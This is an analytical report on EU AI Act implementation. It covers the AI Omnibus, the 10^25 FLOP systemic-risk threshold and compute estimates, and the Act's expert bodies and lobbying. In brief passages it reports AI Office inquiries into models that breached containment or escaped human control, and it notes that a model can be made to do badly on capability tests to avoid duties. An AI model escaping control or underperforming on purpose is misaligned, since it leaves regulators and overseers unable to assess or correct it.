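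The most likely explanation is political. Parliament wanted to move all the sectors, most governments opposed moving any, and a large member state cared especially about machinery. Both sides also needed a deal before August. Manufacturers in the other sectors instead got possible relief under Article 2(13).

### Duplicate rules and lost protection

Supporters of moving product laws argue that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws that address the same danger. Even if both laws lead to the same design, the manufacturer must study two sets of requirements and follow standards that different experts may have written. DIGITALEUROPE estimated the unnecessary cost of the rules at up to €31 billion. The Commission estimated that its own proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, but the two figures are not comparable because that proposal did not move any product law.

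The phrase "double regulation" exaggerates the problem, because Section A already provides for one combined assessment. The legislators were inconsistent about the overlap. In recital 37 they wrote that the AI Act adds to product law "without duplicating" it, and in recital 42 that applying it alongside machinery law "might lead to overlaps". They also told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both kinds of law, and to publish guidelines on combining the two. If these measures work, they could remove much of the duplication without moving any more products.

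Agustín Reyna, head of the consumer association BEUC, objected that the AI Omnibus removed "critical AI systems from the rules" and allowed later delegated acts that could undermine safeguards. A large coalition of privacy and civil rights groups also saw the reform as a rollback of protection (The Next Web, 2026).

Reyna's first objection will be too strong if the Commission writes equivalent requirements into machinery law on time. The second is harder to dismiss. EUROGIP accepts that the legislators meant to reorganise the duties and keep them in force, but says the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

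Moving laws out of Section A can also make compliance harder for some companies. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, warned that moving all of them would split the AI Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". The final law creates a smaller version of this problem. A company that sells the same human-detection system for robot arms and lifts may have to follow machinery law for the arms and the AI Act for the lifts. This may be more work than before, although a manufacturer that makes only robot arms benefits from having its rules in one place.

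### Progress on the delegated acts

The Commission received both new powers on 27 July 2026. When EUROGIP reviewed the changes on 6 August, the delegated acts for machinery were still to come. The main deadlines are:

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | The Commission publishes guidelines on combining the AI Act with the product laws in Section A |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission adopts the delegated acts under Article 2(13) |
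| 28 January 2028 | Assessment bodies that already work under Section A laws apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements start to apply to Section A products, and the delegated acts for machinery must apply |

The objection periods tighten this schedule. If the Commission adopts an act under Article 2(13) on the last permitted day and notifies it at once, Parliament and Council can have until 2 February 2028 to object. Manufacturers would then have six months to adjust. For machinery, the Commission must notify its act by 2 April 2028 to allow the full four months of scrutiny. Manufacturers would need to know the act's contents much earlier to design their machines accordingly.

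Until machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. The delegated act is still needed because it creates the requirements that the standards help manufacturers meet.

If the act under Article 2(13) is late, or if Parliament or the Council blocks it, the AI Act's requirements still apply in full to products such as medical devices, and manufacturers pay for any duplication. If the machinery act is late or blocked, however, the AI Act's detailed requirements do not apply to a robot arm's collision detector. The arm must still meet the general safety rules for machines, but the people working next to it would bear the risk.

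## The computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model does not fit easily into Annex I or Annex III, because the same language model can draft emails, write software or screen job applicants. Parliament and the Council therefore set a threshold for the computation used in training. Under the AI Act, a model belongs to the "systemic risk" category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

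Negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, and it has not changed. Developers now use far more computation for their largest models, which is a reason to raise it, but there is also a case for lowering it because they achieve more with each operation.

### How the negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for providers of all "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that others can adapt. In October, the Spanish Council presidency suggested tiers, with light duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most capable.

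France, Germany and Italy objected in November. In a joint paper they proposed codes of conduct for model developers, initially with no penalties for breaking them. They argued that the risk comes from how people apply a model, so the Act should regulate applications. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, took much the same position. Both were trying to catch up with far richer American companies.

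Supporters of rules for models replied that a firm building on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model. If the law regulated only applications, a small maker of recruitment software would be responsible for defects that only the model's developer could fix.

The political agreement of December 2023 kept the tiers. The Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by then were far below it, so the strict duties would at first apply to American companies. A US executive order had just set a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, for reporting duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

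In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says that training with this much computation indicates that a model could significantly affect the EU market, through its reach or its possible harm to health, safety, rights or society. This gives a reason for using computation as a measure, but does not explain why the threshold is 10^25 rather than a third or three times that figure.

### Presumption, notification and designation

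A model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk is risk that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to the products built on the model.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training used less compute.

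The European Commission's *Article 52* and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the procedure:

1. The provider estimates the total computation before it begins the main training run.
2. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining how it arrived at it.
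3. The provider may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Before a rejection, it must send the provider a draft and hear its response.
5. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model before its training is complete. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep track of the computing it uses, because later training also counts. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

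For designations below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
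- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

These criteria let the Commission consider how many people depend on a model as well as what it can do, so a popular model with modest capabilities might qualify because of its impact. The Commission can update the annex by delegated act. It can also act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts.

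All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* sets out additional duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

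Crossing the threshold also affects developers of open-source models, who are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties but lose that exemption if their model has systemic risk.

No authority has to approve a model before its release. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, require safeguards or order a recall. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

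### Arguing a model out of the tier

The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can avoid the systemic-risk classification only by producing evidence that convinces the Commission, whereas the maker of a recruitment tool can decide for itself that Article 6(3) exempts the tool from high-risk status.

The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a few mediocre test scores are unlikely to be enough.

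A provider may also accept that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards. If a model could help someone design a biological weapon, the European Commission considers the risk present even if the provider has trained the model to refuse. The provider can use the safeguards to show that it meets its duties. This is sensible, because otherwise good safeguards would release a provider from the obligation to maintain them.

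The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts those arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

Although the threshold is a fixed number, the Commission assesses whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, would have been close to the most advanced in 2023. Today its provider could contest its classification by pointing to rivals that used many times as much computation, and the Commission also takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. Successful rebuttals could therefore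 shrink the tier without any change to the law.

Providers have a less certain route to removing models already in the tier. Article 52 lets a provider request reassessment six months after a designation under the Annex XIII criteria, if it has new reasons. The article gives no matching right to a provider whose model entered through the presumption and has since fallen behind the most advanced models. The European Commission says it may consider information submitted after the notification and may set conditions for a later reassessment. This helps such providers, but reassessment remains at the Commission's discretion.

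### Calculating the computation

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The usual estimate for a large "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is therefore:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

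The first two rows of the table are invented examples. The other two use figures that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published for models they released in 2024.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Example B | 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
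| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too high. The Commission recommends the formula only for some dense models, so the provider of a model like DeepSeek's has to count the operations used in training.

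Providers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume 50 per cent utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

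The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent. The true figure for Example A could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin is necessary when a company must estimate before training, but it makes the threshold less precise than it appears for models near it.

The formula covers the main training run. The total for the threshold should include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions:

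| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that changes the model's parameters | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
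| | Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff better methods |

Under the rule on synthetic data, which is training material that software generates, the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on whether that data is public. Suppose the developer of Example A uses another model with a trillion parameters to write a trillion tokens of training text. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps the text private, Example A's total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the law presumes systemic risk, but if the text is public, the total stays at 9 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic text because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

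### New versions and modified models

Developers often release several versions of a model under different names. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the compute used for a renamed version counts toward the same total. If the developer of Example A later used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

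The same approach can delay compliance. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission acknowledges that this period may also cover a version released now, if it comes from an older training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because that can depend on unpublished training details. The approach means the Commission doesn't have to decide which updates are large enough to create a new model, but it could leave providers of some recent releases without enforceable duties for another eight months.

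A company that modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training. If the original training used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The modified version of such a model keeps its systemic-risk status, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

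The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because the same amount of extra training data takes more computation on a larger model. It expects the rule to apply to few companies at present. Most businesses that adapt a model to their own documents are therefore not subject to duties designed for leading laboratories.

The one-third rule can leave a gap near the threshold. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.4 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so under the rule the company is not a provider and nobody has to notify the Commission. Modifications that use little computation pose a greater problem, because they can include removing a model's safeguards. The Commission calls the rule "indicative", and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities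 or systemic risk. The Commission could apply that test directly in such cases, though a company relying only on the one-third figure would not expect it to.

### Why computation is an imperfect measure

Training compute is a practical test because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model yet to evaluate for safety. It also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute works best as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, and that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act partly follows that logic by letting a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it also applies the full set of duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

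The threshold becomes a less accurate filter as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026. This is only a rough guide, because the study measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not improve at the same pace.

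Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons in early 2025 that large numbers of models had probably exceeded the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names two further techniques that undermine such thresholds, distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can gain much of the stronger one's ability and still have a low training-compute total, because that total excludes the computation used to train the stronger model. Including that computation would be hard to justify if it put every small model trained this way in the tier, regardless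 of ability.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. The computation it uses counts toward the threshold because it changes the model's parameters. A moderate amount of this training may improve reasoning far more than the same amount of ordinary pre-training, but both count equally toward the threshold.

Computation that a model uses after release does not count toward the threshold. A model may solve harder problems if it can work on them for an hour instead of a minute, and a user can run many copies at once, but neither changes the training figure. The Commission could take this into account through Annex XIII by testing a model with the time and tools that users will give it.

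The measure can also overstate a model's capabilities, since a developer can use a great deal of computation on poor data or an unsuccessful design and end up with a mediocre model. That developer can use the rebuttal procedure, but the provider of a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to draw attention to it.

### The Joint Research Centre and the alternatives

In March 2025 the Commission announced that its AI Office would clarify how models are classified, drawing on a research project at the Joint Research Centre, which had earlier assessed nuclear power. The Centre also set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models count as general-purpose and which of those pose systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took into account the pool's advice, a public consultation and comments from other experts. It did not attribute any particular rule to the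 pool, so the pool's influence is hard to judge.

The guidelines kept computation as the main test for whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft suggested a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP. The final version uses 10^23 and also requires that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission raised the figure because several models behind the draft were non-commercial research projects, which it considered unrepresentative. It described computation as an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present, and it may use benchmarks in future.

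That tenfold change took less than three months from the start of the consultation to the final text. The Commission could move quickly because the lower threshold is only guidance, whereas changing the 10^25 threshold requires a delegated act.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, based on projections of how much computation developers will devote to training and how they will divide it among models of different sizes. A threshold that instead moved with the largest models, covering only those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

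A relative threshold would keep the tier small and fit the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. But if one company did an enormous training run, its rivals could escape their duties even though their models were no less capable than before. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reviewed how the relationship between computation and performance has changed and concluded that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines several measures of risk. An index could catch an efficient model such as DeepSeek's, but it would also give companies more to dispute, because someone must choose the tests and weight them.

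Capability tests also have weaknesses. Developers can train a model to do well on a known benchmark, or make it do badly if a high score brings extra duties. Results also depend on how much time and which tools testers give the model. A provider can get reliable results only once the model exists, whereas with a computation threshold the provider and the regulator have notice in advance. These drawbacks are a reason to use computation to decide which models to examine, and capability tests to decide which of them to keep in the tier.

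### The dispute over changing the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to change the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary. A government that wanted to force a change could sue the Commission for failing to act and would have to show that it had no reasonable ground for waiting.

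The article gives "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change the threshold, but does not indicate whether it should go up or down. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which supports a lower threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, which supports a higher threshold if the tier is meant for a few leading models.

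The disagreement is partly about what the category is for. If it exists to cover the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with them, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests. But newer models are not a reason to raise the threshold if the purpose is to control dangerous abilities, since an older model that could help an amateur attack a power network would remain just as useful to the attacker. The Act's definitions fit the first purpose better, while most of the duties make more sense for the second.

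*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Both countries had opposed binding rules for models in 2023, and the issue became more pressing as their companies trained larger models. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025) lists Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers affected by the new rules.

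Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. They may not have shared the two governments' aims, since an expert could want a revision either because the threshold covers too many ordinary models or because it misses efficient ones. The Act already allowed rebuttals, so the experts presumably wanted a procedure that worked better in practice.

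The political climate favoured raising the threshold. In a 2024 report for the Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had cited the rules on general-purpose models as an example of regulation that holds back innovation. US vice-president JD Vance had called the EU's approach restrictive, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. Pinsent Masons thought a higher threshold would fit this agenda, while a lower one would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved.

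The Commission planned to brief governments on an update at the AI Board's meeting of 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the subject separate from its wider reform of digital law. Experts and governments had urged a change, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to one in April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

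There are some reasons for a delay. Companies plan large training runs far ahead, and a threshold that changed every year would make it harder for them to know which duties they would have. The Commission was also about to gain its enforcement powers and had little experience of how the threshold worked. But the same argument could be made every year, and it becomes weaker once the Commission has notifications from providers and can see which models the threshold covers.

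### What has happened since April 2026

The AI Omnibus did not change the threshold. The European Commission's official text of Article 51, which includes the amendments in force from 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25.

Enforcement has begun on other questions. In November 2026, the AI Office briefed the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission appointed the panel only in June, and its members were still deciding what to work on first. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal by early December.

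The number of models that exceed 10^25 FLOP is also uncertain. In April 2026, the compliance news site Tech Jack Solutions put it at 12 and attributed the figure to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training computation. A month later, the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number at more than 30 and presented this as rapid growth. The lower figure cannot be a full count, because Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. The total is now almost certainly higher.

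Epoch's figures are not a count of the models in the legal category. Epoch estimates the computation used for many models because companies rarely publish it. It may also list two versions separately that the Commission treats as one model, and some of the models may not be on the EU market. The Commission's public list under Article 52 would be a better source, unless it omits too many models for reasons of confidentiality.

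### The costs of too low and too high a threshold

If the threshold is too low, companies with unremarkable models have to pay for evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security. The cost is hardest on smaller developers, and those that publish open models also lose their exemption from some documentation duties. Some may stop training a model just before it reaches the threshold, or keep it out of Europe. The AI Office may also spend its time on routine cases instead of examining the few models that could do serious damage.

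If the threshold is too high, a capable model can reach the market with no one required under this chapter to test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or guard it against theft. Designating the model later would not undo all of the damage, because a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot retrieve the copies.

Suppose a higher threshold would free 20 models from the duties and save €5 million a year on each, or €100 million a year in total. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that those duties would have prevented a disaster costing €100 billion, the expected loss from removing them would also be €100 million a year. These figures are invented, but the real dispute involves the same comparison. Companies can calculate their costs fairly well, while nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the duties would prevent a disaster.

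It is also easier to correct the classification of a harmless model above the threshold than to catch a dangerous model below it. The harmless model's provider knows that the model is classified, holds the evidence and has a strong reason to contest the classification. A dangerous model's provider has no reason to come forward, so the Commission must find the model and build a case under Annex XIII. This favours a fairly low threshold, as long as the Commission decides on rebuttals quickly. If dozens of providers had to wait a year for a decision, the rebuttal procedure would do little to reduce the burden of a low threshold.

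A better arrangement might separate notification from the heavier duties. Providers would report every model above a low threshold, and the heavier duties would apply only to those that also passed a capability test. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, but the Act ties notification and the heavier duties to the same condition, so Parliament and Council would probably have to change the law to separate them.

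## Expert groups and lobbyists: who was heard, and what influence can be shown

Three bodies advise the Commission on the AI Act: a scientific panel of independent experts, an advisory forum of companies, campaigners and academics, and a board of national officials. The panel and the forum began work only in June 2026. By then the Commission had finished its first review of Annex III, Parliament and the Council had agreed on the AI Omnibus, and lobbyists had been meeting lawmakers about the Act for years.

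### The scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, including which ones pose systemic risk, and can help national authorities with investigations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission selects them through a public call and may appoint up to three nationals of any one EU country. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

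The Commission filled all 60 seats on the scientific panel on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most members work in academia and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Five members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, have present or past ties to one research centre at the University of Cambridge. Few institutions specialise in the risks of advanced AI, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but it may narrow the panel's range of views.

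During their term, experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A former employee can therefore serve. Experts must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as a conflict, including those of close relatives, and the declarations are public. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules. The regulation has no specific rule for company funding of an expert's laboratory, although the expert would probably have to declare the funding.

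The rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission. Experts may not take instructions from anyone, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 68. But the Commission appoints them, chooses who works on each task and pays them for tasks requested by the AI Office. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre also run the panel's secretariat.

### Qualified alerts

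The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert only if the panel has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground can cover a model above 10^25 FLOP that its provider has failed to report, as well as a highly capable model below that threshold.

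The procedure has four steps:

1. Members of the panel prepare an alert, which they can do on their own initiative.
2. A majority of all members approves it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The panel sends the AI Office its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point for the provider.
4. Within two weeks, the AI Office decides whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If it does none of these, it closes the alert.

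An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The two-week deadline is also not very strict, because the AI Office can ask for more information and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.

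Suppose a company trains an efficient model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP that finds software flaws as well as the leading models do. The company does not have to notify the Commission. If it publishes the model's parameters, panel members can test the model themselves and include the results in an alert. Otherwise, the panel may need the company's internal documents.

A third of the members must authorise a rapporteur, the expert leading the task, to ask the Commission to demand those documents. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the experts assigned to help may see the documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so most of the members voting may have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence.

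The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. Outsiders might not know if it had, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions, subject to confidentiality, but does not expressly require it to publish alerts. The European Commission reports that the panel has already contributed to enforcement less formally, by supplying questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

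### The advisory forum

The scientific panel excludes people who work for AI providers, while the advisory forum includes both them and their critics. Under *Article 67* of the AI Act, the European Commission appoints the forum's members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, as well as smaller and larger companies. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards bodies have permanent seats. The article does not require members to declare their interests.

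The advisory forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* adds that the Commission must consult the forum before requesting technical standards or adopting common specifications, which are the Commission's own substitute for standards. The Commission does not have to follow the forum's advice.

The advisory forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth. ECNL defends civil society organisations, has a seat on the forum and wants such groups to have a stronger voice. The other members include academics as well as businesses, so ECNL's count does not show how many represent business.

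ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission finished selecting members nine months after applications closed, so the forum missed the negotiations on the AI Omnibus. In April, more than 35 organisations and researchers had asked the AI Office to make the forum a priority. The consultation on the high-risk guidelines was still open when the forum first met on 19 June, but the members had not yet agreed how to make decisions.

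Members of the AI Act Advisory Forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026). Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial members. The forum also discussed AI companions, which are closely related to the emotional-support chatbots that the Commission had struggled to place in Annex III.

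### The AI Board

Each member state's government appoints one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once. The European Commission's *Article 65* requires the Board to work objectively and impartially but does not require its members to declare their interests. That makes sense for officials whose job is to represent governments, but it leaves the public with little information about which companies have advised those governments.

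The AI Office attends the AI Board's meetings without a vote, provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. Until now, the country holding the Council presidency has chaired the meetings. New rules that the Board endorsed on 18 November provide for an elected chair with a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

The Board's advice is not binding, but the governments represented on it also vote in the Council, which can object to a delegated act, and their officials vote on implementing acts. So when many members said during the first review of Annex III that they saw no need for changes, the Commission had more reason to listen than if academics had said so.

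### How these powers compare with the Platform's

| | Platform on Sustainable Finance | Scientific panel | Advisory forum | AI Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU agencies, business, civil society and universities | 60 independent experts | 174 selected members and five permanent ones | One representative per member state |
| Who chooses them | Mainly the Commission | The Commission | The Commission, except for permanent members | National governments |
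| Safeguard against bias | Mixed membership | Limits on ties to AI providers, and public declarations | Balance of interests | General duty of impartiality |
| When the Commission must involve it | Before setting taxonomy criteria | When the panel issues an alert | Before requesting standards or adopting common specifications | Before acting on an alert |
| Can it make the Commission answer within a fixed time? | No | Yes, through an alert | No | No |
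| Must the Commission follow its advice? | No | No | No | No |

The Platform has more say over the content of the green list than the scientific panel has over the AI Act's lists, because the Commission does not have to consult the panel before changing Annex III, the exemption or the computing threshold. The panel's alert concerns an individual model, so it helps determine whether that model falls within a category that others have defined.

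The Platform's advice on gas and nuclear power was public, so anyone could see where the Commission had departed from it. The panel's opinions should allow similar comparisons for AI, unless they are kept confidential. No such opinions existed when legislators negotiated the original Act or the AI Omnibus.

### Counts of lobbying

Most of the widely cited lobbying figures for the AI Act come from Corporate Europe Observatory, sometimes working with the German group LobbyControl. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) describes the Observatory as a "research and campaign group" that challenges corporations' influence over EU policy. The Observatory therefore has an interest in showing that this influence is large. Its counts are still useful because they rely partly on public records that others can check.

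Organisations that lobby the EU declare their yearly spending in the EU Transparency Register. The two groups used these declarations to put technology firms' lobbying spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The Observatory's earlier figure for 2021, quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), was more than €97 million.

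Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* reports a lower figure of €73 million for large technology companies, taken from a separate ranking, the EU Corporate League 2026. The figure is probably lower because the ranking covers only 173 companies and trade associations from all sectors. Technology spends the most, ahead of banking at €66.7 million and energy at €52 million. Technology's spending has risen by nearly 60 per cent since 2020, but energy's has risen by 63 per cent, so the growth is not unique to companies facing new AI rules.

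The figures on meetings relate more directly to AI:

| What the Observatory counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings between members of Parliament and business interests on the AI Act | Up to February 2023 | At least 565 |
| Share of members' AI meetings that were with corporate interests | 2019–2022 | 56% |
| The same share | 2023, before the final negotiations ended | 66% |
| Share of senior Commission officials' AI meetings that were with industry | 2023, before the final negotiations ended | 86% |

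The first figure comes from PYMNTS and the others from Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. If the 565 meetings make up the 56 per cent, members also held roughly 440 meetings with other people. Campaigners, academics and public bodies therefore had considerable access to Parliament, though much less to the Commission's senior officials.

These counts leave out telephone calls, unrecorded meetings and conversations at conferences. A short courtesy visit counts the same as a detailed discussion of Article 6. The Commission's figure covers only senior officials, although more junior staff often draft the text. The counts can also be too high, because a meeting listed under "AI" may have been about research funding.

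The spending figures in the register are companies' own estimates of their total EU lobbying costs, so they don't show how much Meta spent on the AI Act or how much an energy company spent on the taxonomy. The energy sector's €52 million in 2026 also does little to explain the Commission's 2022 decision on gas. The Observatory and LobbyControl consider the total for all sectors an underestimate.

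Regulators have far fewer people working on some of these questions than companies do. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. The imbalance matters most where officials depend on companies for technical information, though they do not necessarily accept everything the companies tell them.

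### Why access does not prove influence

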